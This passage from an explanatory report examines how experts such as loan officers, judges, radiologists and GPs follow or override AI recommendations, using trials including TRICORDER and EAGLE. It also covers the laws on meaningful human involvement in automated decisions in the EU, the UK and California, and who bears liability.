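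Experts can cancel out these gains by overriding too often. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by the information systems researcher Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations. Their decisions improved when they disagreed selectively but got worse when they disagreed too much.

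Experts can also add value that measures of accuracy miss. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), researchers worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it.

### Incentives to follow or reject a prediction

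Experts may also follow a recommendation because rejecting it could harm them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who treats the recommendation as the default and faces a penalty for departing from it. For example, a judge might fear the reaction if they release someone the algorithm rated high-risk and that person then offends. The judge may therefore follow a recommendation they believe is wrong, so their decisions reveal less of what they know.

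The economist Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations affect bail decisions separately from the information they contain. Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant offends.

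Public scrutiny before an election can make judges follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without noticeably improving the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

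Expecting a score can make people use their own information better. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports a randomized trial at a bank that lends to small businesses. Its credit committee members worked harder and got more done when they expected a credit score to become available. Part of the score's benefit therefore came before anyone saw it, perhaps because members expected others to compare their judgement with it.

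*Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Luong, Kumar and Lang, 2020) reports an experiment on organizational practices, including incentives. Participants evaluated past loan applications with an AI's help and earned money for good decisions. People and the AI together could do better than either alone, and profits rose most when a firm had both an accurate AI and well-designed practices. When the AI was not accurate enough, people did better without it. Better incentives therefore can't make up for a poor model, and people with the wrong incentives may fail to benefit from an accurate one.

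A bank that pays loan officers for the number of loans they approve gives them a reason to override the model's rejections but not its approvals. If the bank instead paid them partly by how the loans perform, they might reject any applicant who seemed at all risky, because the bank would still have no record of the good borrowers they turned away.

### Unequal effects of discretion

The freedom to override can reduce unequal treatment or increase it. In the Colorado trial, workers without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. Workers with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. The size of this change is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

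Gaps in harm between groups, such as low-income and other children, also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but these changes were not statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills estimate that if the algorithm had decided alone, with the 30% of children with the highest scores being investigated, there would have been significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own. The algorithm relied on past contact with the agency, which is more common in some groups. The workers could consider whether the new allegation justified a visit.

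People can also apply the same advice unequally. The economist Youngjoo Jung ran an experiment with 720 Egyptian loan officers, who were too generous towards male applicants. Paying the officers for performance made them screen applications more carefully and eliminated the bias. But when generative AI suggested approving a low-quality loan, officers were more likely to follow the suggestion if the applicant had a male name. To detect this, a bank would need to check its officers' overrides as well as the AI's recommendations.

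With regular feedback, people may learn to correct a biased AI. *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations* (Luong, Kumar and Lang, 2021) describes a small pilot in which participants reviewed loans over ten rounds. Some worked with an AI that favoured one group of applicants over another. After each round they learned how well they and the AI had done, and over time their decisions became less biased and more profitable than those of the AI alone. Real loan officers may have to wait years for the same feedback.

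### Deciding who may override

The differences between judges suggest that an organization could give more freedom to experts whose overrides have been right in the past. But it would need many overrides from each expert to identify them. Suppose a loan officer was right in 24 of 40 overrides, or 60%. An officer whose overrides were no better than coin flips would still do at least that well about 13% of the time, so in an office of 50 such officers, about six or seven would look skilled. An officer who was guessing would be very unlikely to get 120 of 200 overrides right, which is also 60%.

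Because of selective labels, these records also show whether officers were right to approve applicants, but not whether they were right to decline them. A bank could fill this gap by lending to a small random share of the applicants its officers wanted to decline. Some of those borrowers would default, but the bank would learn how often its officers were right to decline applicants.

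## Fitting AI advice into daily work

Experts can't follow or override predictions they never look at. Suppose a clinic's doctors would normally miss 100 patients with a heart condition, and the clinic buys a tool that detects 80% of such patients. If the doctors use the tool on 20 of the 100, it flags 16. If they follow up on half of those flags, they find 8 more patients. A perfect tool used on the same 20 patients would raise that to only 10, but using the original tool on 60 of the 100 would raise it to 24.

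### A stethoscope that few doctors used

A large trial in British general practice had this problem. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 205 practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records heart sounds and the heart's electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then classify the recording as positive or negative for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease.

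Earlier studies of AI stethoscopes had promising results. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a study of 2,960 US adults in which an AI stethoscope had an area under the curve of 0.85 for detecting a weakly pumping heart. In a randomized trial in Nigeria, an AI stethoscope doubled detection of a heart muscle disease linked to pregnancy.

In the British trial, however, practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices over 12 months (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device also made no significant difference to how many diagnoses came through a hospital admission, often a sign that doctors found the disease late.

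The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients. Their 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. Even if every examination was of a different patient, they examined only 1.8% of the registered patients.

### Why the comparison by use is weaker

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients whom clinicians had examined with the device with similar patients in the control practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley gives the results:

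| Condition | Rate of diagnosis relative to similar patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Heart valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

The BBC and the Guardian reported this comparison in August 2025, after a conference presentation, and described the trial as a success. The randomized comparison came out months later with the full paper.

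Comparing patients by whether they were examined with the device gives weaker evidence, because clinicians chose whom to examine. A doctor is more likely to use the device when a patient is breathless or has swollen legs, and such patients are more likely to have heart failure whether or not the doctor uses AI. The researchers matched patients on their records, but the records may not show what made the doctor suspicious. To be included, control patients needed only one face-to-face consultation, which could have been about something unrelated to the heart. The comparison also leaves out about half of the examined patients, because the researchers lacked the information to link them to their records.

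A short calculation shows how far the two results conflict. Let *u* be the share of heart failure diagnoses that would have occurred anyway among the patients examined with the device, and let *R* be the factor by which an examination raises their rate of diagnosis. Across all the patients in these practices, the number of diagnoses then changes by a factor of

1 + *u* × (*R* − 1)

If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, *u* was at most 1.8%. With *R* at 2.33, total diagnoses would have risen by about 2.4%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise of 22%, according to its protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025). For a rise that large, clinicians would have had to examine the patients who account for about one in six heart failure diagnoses. The trial therefore can't rule out that the device helps the few patients examined with it.

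However, the examined patients probably had an above-average risk. A reader's comment on Lumley's post quotes the paper as saying that they were older and had more high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. If their risk was three times the average, they would account for about 5% of diagnoses, and an examination effect of 2.33 would have raised the total by about 7%. The top of the trial's interval is only 2%, so the true effect is probably smaller. An effect of 1.28, the lowest value in the interval for examined patients, would fit both results.

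The trial's main measure also made a benefit harder to see. The algorithm detects only the kind of heart failure in which the main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, but the researchers counted all kinds of heart failure, partly because general practices don't record the kind consistently.

### Why use of the device fell

*The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay's commentary on the trial, reports that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope by month 12. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% had stopped or used it infrequently. Pillay also reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

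A recording with the AI stethoscope took 15 seconds, but clinicians also needed an app on their own smartphones, a Bluetooth connection to the device, and a mobile or Wi-Fi signal to reach the algorithms. Pillay reports that clinicians sometimes struggled to get a clear recording, and that they had to enter the results into the patient's record by hand. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a connection to the record system above payment. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an Imperial College London article, Medcalf reports that Mihir Kelshiker also blamed the extra steps and the poor fit with record systems.

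These explanations come from the clinicians and the trial team. The trial did not compare a device connected to patient records with one that wasn't, so it can't show how much a connection would have helped.

False alarms may also have discouraged clinicians. According to Digital Health, blood tests or heart scans found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the device had flagged for it. Such a device can still be useful in a search for an uncommon disease, but a doctor who sees two false alarms for every real case may decide it is not worth using.

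The researchers' protocol included a review after six months. If practices were averaging fewer than five recordings a month, the researchers could make changes such as providing more training, moving devices to other practices or connecting the device to patient records. Over the whole year, the average was about 11 recordings a month. But if Pillay's figures are right, the average without the five busiest practices was below 8, and many practices had stopped using the device altogether. An organization that tracks only average use could miss that some users have stopped.

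### Advice inside a report that doctors already read

In the United States, the EAGLE trial added AI advice to a report that doctors were already reading. Its algorithm looked for signs of a weakly pumping heart in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. According to Pillay, the result appeared in the ECG report, and an automatic alert in the patient's record recommended a heart scan. Almost all the doctors used the AI advice.

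*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the results for 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The two groups had a similar number of heart scans, which suggests that the AI advice helped doctors choose the right patients to scan.

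The contrast between EAGLE and TRICORDER fits the clinicians' complaints about extra steps, but it doesn't prove that placement in the workflow caused the different results. The trials used different devices in different health systems. EAGLE's patients were also much more likely to have the condition the AI was looking for. In TRICORDER's control practices, only about 0.2% of registered patients received a new diagnosis of heart failure. EAGLE's AI read ECGs from people who already had a reason to have one, whereas TRICORDER left clinicians to pick out suitable patients during ordinary appointments.

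The Colorado child protection trial also added AI advice to an existing step, the teams' review of each report. The teams noted the AI's score in most cases.

### Three radiology departments with an unexplained second opinion

Experts may also open a tool's results every time and still make little use of them. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They documented more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

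In all three departments, radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI's result. The tools had performed well in published studies, but their results came with no explanation. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's view.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scan of the chest | Mammogram | One X-ray of the hand |
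| AI's output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes marking suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' uncertainty before seeing it | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated the AI's result and often changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own estimate |

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their judgements. When the tool circled a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in and scrolled back and forth through the surrounding tissue. A white dot that continues from one image to the next is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast to judge how dense the spot was, and looked at earlier scans to see whether it had grown.

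Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist checked three spots that the AI had marked, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another found that two marked spots were normal parts of bones. Radiologists who overruled the AI after checking it felt more confident in their own diagnosis.

The breast radiologists each read mammograms from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. The AI often marked areas they had already judged normal, such as old scars, and they dismissed most of these marks without looking closely. Their hardest decision was whether an abnormality was malignant, and the AI's unexplained marks helped little with that. One radiologist said the tool was better than she was at seeing tiny calcium deposits but also marked many harmless ones.

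The bone age radiologists compared a child's hand X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. They had welcomed the AI but could not understand how it arrived at an answer such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist put a child's bone age between 8 and 9, while the AI put it close to 10. She looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

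Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how much the AI could reduce radiologists' uncertainty, how much time the radiologists had, and how much other evidence they could use to check the AI's results. For example, radiologists can examine a marked spot in many more ways on a CT scan than on a single X-ray. The study covered only three departments, so it can't separate these reasons. Attitudes and seniority probably don't explain the difference, because radiologists in all three departments were positive about adopting AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

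The study also can't show which department used its tool best. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the lung department as achieving "engaged augmentation", but they did not measure whether its diagnoses became more accurate. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore many of their AI's marks. In one case, though, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague who read the new images judged it benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient a second visit, but nobody knew the long-term outcome.

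### The time it takes to question the AI

Lebovitz and colleagues describe the extra time that the lung radiologists' checks took, but did not measure it in minutes. A check that took a breast radiologist one minute per patient would add an hour and 40 minutes to a day with 100 patients.

Radiologists usually ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are unsure. The AI gave one on every case, so they also spent time resolving disagreements about cases they had found simple. A hospital could reduce this burden by showing the AI's result only for some cases, but it couldn't choose those cases based only on the radiologist's doubts, because people can miss a nodule without feeling unsure.

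Organizations often buy AI to save time. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who expect this may press experts to decide faster, and that the experts may then accept or ignore the AI's results without checking them.

### Staffing and training

An organization can make time for AI advice by changing who does the work. The MASAI breast screening trial, for example, tested a workflow in which one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms.

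A general practice might instead have someone other than the doctor operate an AI stethoscope. Trained study coordinators did this in a study of 357 patients, which Hinze describes in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of the 13 cases of moderate or severe valve disease that produced an audible sound (92.3%), while a traditional stethoscope detected 6 (46.2%), but the AI stethoscope also raised more false alarms. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the device's maker. The study shows that trained staff can get good recordings, but it doesn't show that a busy practice would have the staff to make them.

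Training is harder to assess. In TRICORDER, each practice with the device was due to receive one in-person session, in which trainers would install the app, pair every clinician's phone with every stethoscope, demonstrate an examination and leave instruction sheets in the consulting rooms. The control practices received neither the device nor the training, so the trial tested the two together. The combination was not enough to sustain use, but the trial can't show whether a second session would have helped. More training also wouldn't have removed the need to enter results by hand.

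### Choosing a tool and testing it locally

The people who choose a tool are often not the people who have to fit it into their work. In the TRICORDER trial, practices volunteered and their leaders gave consent, but individual clinicians had to find time to use the device during appointments.

The lung and breast tools in the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied were add-ons to imaging products already in use there. Many US breast imaging centres bought such tools after the government in 2003 required insurers to pay for their use. A centre could therefore have a financial reason to own a tool even if its radiologists mostly ignored the results.

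Even the bone age radiologists, who had eagerly agreed to help study their AI tool in clinical use, rarely changed a judgement because of it. These observations come from one hospital, so they can't show how much difference it makes when experts choose their own tools.

The bone age tool also shows why an organization should test the specific output its own experts will see. In published studies, the tool agreed with radiologists in more than 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. At the hospital, its estimate of the age itself roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Estimates of 8½ and almost 10 may both fall within the normal range for the same child, so testing only the normal-or-abnormal answer would not have shown the hospital how often its radiologists would see a conflicting age.

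A local test might also have led the hospital to change the display. Researchers could already produce maps of the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the tool's estimate, but the hospital's version did not include them. The radiologists had wondered aloud whether the AI based its estimate on the fingers or the wrist. A map might have shown them, though not whether the estimate was right.

AI tools can also be less accurate in daily use than in studies of past records. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of 20 studies had evaluated AI tools in live or prospective emergency department settings. Where researchers compared results across several sites, the tools did worse than they had on past records, although some still appeared to reduce deaths among high-risk patients. This is good evidence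 for testing a tool locally, but it doesn't show how much local testing improves decisions.

### Professional standing

Experts may also think a tool is meant for less experienced people. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (2022) gave emergency physicians suggested diagnoses while they assessed new patients, with a researcher standing in for an automated system. In interviews, the physicians tended not to think they would benefit from the tool themselves. They disagreed about whether it suited trainees, and they wanted its suggestions kept out of the patient's record.

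These interviews show what physicians thought of the tool, but not how much their views would affect its use. Attitudes were positive in all three radiology departments, yet use differed, so an organization should be cautious about predicting use from what experts say.

### Finding out what limits use

*Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, 2025) reviewed studies from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI perform together. Many of these factors depend on others. For example, more training may achieve little if experts have no time to use what they learn, and giving them more time may not help much unless they can check the AI's answer.

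Usage data can show where a tool is failing, and interviews can suggest why. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) used both to study a language model built into the record system of Kenyan clinics. It drew on data from every consultation over eight months and the views of 42 staff.

An organization with many sites can then test the most likely explanation. A health service could give every practice the same AI stethoscope and the same training, but connect the stethoscope to patient records in a randomly chosen half. If use declined less in the connected practices, the service would know the connection was worth paying for. It would still need to compare diagnoses across all patients in both groups, because greater use doesn't guarantee better decisions.

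## Responsibility and the law on human involvement

Having a person decide with an AI's prediction, instead of letting the AI decide alone, may also change which laws apply. In the EU, the UK and California, data protection rules restrict automated decisions about people or attach extra duties to them. These rules don't cover a decision if a person has really taken part in it. The EU's AI Act, however, covers AI systems in sensitive fields even if a person makes the final decision, and it requires human oversight of those systems.

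### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

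The leading case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

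The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

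The ruling does not make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. On that reasoning, the same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects almost everyone below a cut-off, but only an input at a bank whose loan officers often lend to people below it.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. When one organization both runs the model and employs the person who decides, the main question is whether that person has a real influence on the decision. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2018, that person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed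 the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. According to Freshfields (2026), the data and cybersecurity package containing this proposal is still being negotiated, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

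### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

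UK organizations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

The amended law does not define "meaningful". The data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), offers five criteria (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The person should:

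- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. The organization should also record how the person was involved. In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

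Organizations can easily mistake automated decisions for human ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making some decisions alone. In one case study, a tool rated applicants red, amber or green. The manager concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, even though the manager made the final click. The same hiring process can therefore produce human decisions for the successful applicants and automated ones for the rest.

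California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, uses a similar test. Under the regulations explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, so it could have applied to many decisions that people and AI make together. The regulator narrowed the definition after public comments, partly to make the rules simpler for businesses to follow.

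Businesses that automate significant decisions must comply with California's new rules from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that employers can exempt a tool from these rules by adding meaningful human involvement, but that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

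### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

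Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

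| Law | Effect of real human involvement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision falls outside the rule | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision falls outside the rule | 5 February 2026 |
| California's regulations | The technology falls outside the rule | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system stays covered, and oversight is a duty | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

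### A benefits officer who accepts 98% of recommendations

Suppose an AI recommends whether to grant a welfare benefit, and a benefits officer makes the final decision. The officer accepts 98% of the recommendations and spends less than a minute on each.

Neither figure is enough to establish whether the officer is really deciding. The AI may simply be very accurate, and a minute may be enough for a claim that depends on one date of birth, but not for one with 30 pages of medical evidence.

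The 98% agreement rate also doesn't show how often the officer follows a recommendation to refuse. Suppose the AI recommends granting the benefit in 900 of 1,000 cases and refusing it in 100, and the officer overrides 20 recommendations. If all 20 overrides turn refusals into grants, the officer rejects one in five recommended refusals. If all 20 turn grants into refusals, the officer follows every recommended refusal, which would be much closer to the SCHUFA case, in which a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

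Under the British guidance, the officer must consider the relevant facts in each case, so carefully overriding the AI in 20 cases would not make the other 980 decisions human ones. If the officer only glances at the claims the AI recommends refusing, those refusals are automated, like the rejections of the job applicants marked red.

An EU authority could continue making automated decisions if a law authorized them and provided suitable safeguards. A UK authority could generally do so if it gave claimants the required safeguards. If it used health data to assess a disability benefit, it would also need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal or contractual basis.

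California's rules would probably not apply because, according to the CPPA, the state's privacy act generally does not cover government agencies. A private company would fail California's test if its staff looked only at the recommendation, because the test also requires them to review other relevant information.

Once the AI Act's duties begin, an EU authority will have to give the officer enough support to oversee the system, regardless of how many recommendations the officer accepts. Even a trained officer has only one minute per claim if they must clear 420 claims in seven hours.

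An authority that wants to show real involvement could collect several kinds of evidence:

- **Screen records** that show whether the officer opened the claimant's documents before deciding, especially before a refusal.
- **Written reasons** that refer to facts in the claim instead of repeating the AI's output.
- **Independent judgements** that the officer records for a sample of claims before seeing the recommendation.
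- **Test cases** with known errors, mixed with cases that the AI got right.
- **Working conditions**, including daily targets and whether an override requires a supervisor's permission.

Suppose a later check finds that the AI was wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases. An officer who overrode 20 cases at random would correct one of those errors on average. If 15 of the 20 overrides corrected errors, the officer was clearly using judgement but still left 35 errors uncorrected. The officer could therefore pass a legal test of involvement and still be a weak check on the AI.

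### Who takes the blame

When a decision causes harm, the person who made it is easier to blame than the system that advised them. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. The term compares a person who protects the technology by taking the blame to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

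One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to think a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. The benefits officer is in a similar position, because the authority can say a person made every decision even though it gave the officer a minute for each.

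The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, adopted guidance in April 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and accountable for any resulting harm. The federation also says they should be able to justify following the AI's advice as well as rejecting it. Each state's board makes its own disciplinary decisions, and courts decide malpractice cases separately.

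This position is reasonable when a doctor can check the AI's claim against the patient's notes or images, but harder to defend when the doctor has no practical way to detect an error and the hospital chose the tool.

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold manufacturers responsible. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank.

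### How liability changes an expert's decision

Doctors, like judges, may follow advice they think is wrong because they fear blame for rejecting it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. The participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

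When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. About 73% did when an AI detected the bleed and the radiologist disagreed with it. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist who disagreed with the AI when they learned how often its warnings were false alarms. Participants reacted individually to short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence.

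The threshold formula for weighing two kinds of error shows how this could affect patients. If missing a bleed is nine times as bad as ordering a needless scan, a radiologist should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 10%. Suppose rejecting an AI's warning makes a missed bleed twice as bad for the radiologist personally. The threshold then falls to 1 in 19, about 5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 10% would get scans mainly to protect the radiologist.

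Liability can also lead doctors to ignore good advice from AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US malpractice law generally protects doctors who provide standard care. If an AI correctly recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor who follows it takes a legal risk, while one who ignores it is usually safe. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

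Jurors may not fully share this preference for standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly reduce blame.

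A hospital could reduce its legal risk by not recording when its doctors reject an AI's advice. But it would then lose the evidence it needs to find out which doctors are usually right to override the AI.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

The law scholar Ben Green argues that human oversight rules wrongly assume people will notice and correct a system's errors, which people often fail to do. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms.

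Green argues that such rules can do more harm than good, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and shift the blame to front-line staff when it fails. Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public or its representatives would review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

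The evidence supports Green's demand for testing more than a general claim that oversight fails. Child protection workers often resisted wrong risk scores, but most physicians did not report that an AI for heart sounds was failing, so an agency can't assume that oversight will work or that it will fail. The agency also needs evidence before removing the person, because the AI alone may do worse.

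### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, is one reason to keep a person involved even if the AI makes fewer errors. A claimant may have a document that the AI never received, and someone must have the power to accept it and change the outcome.

This supports having a person hear appeals, but not necessarily having one make every first decision. But few people appeal. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed denials. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, but many wrong denials may have gone unchallenged.

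Another reason is dignity. On this view, it is disrespectful to decide something important about a person from a profile without anyone considering them as an individual. The idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. He argues that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. The argument that human review respects people's dignity also gives little support to token review, because an officer who clicks "refuse" without reading the claim shows the claimant no respect.

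People may also need to consider aims that are not in the data. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because they were in hospital. A model trained on past decisions may correctly predict a refusal, but an officer can ask whether refusing this claimant would serve the deadline's purpose. This works only if the officer has the legal power to make exceptions and the time to notice that one is needed.

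### A promise of human review in Medicare

A pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, depends on a promise of human review. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in January 2026 and planned to run it for six years. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

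Under WISeR, private companies use AI and other tools to check whether selected treatments meet Medicare's rules. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Doctors can request approval in advance. If they don't, the company reviews the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays.

When CMS announced the pilot in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. Requests that meet the rules don't need a clinician's final decision. This selective automation has a person decide the cases where an error is most likely to deprive a patient of care.

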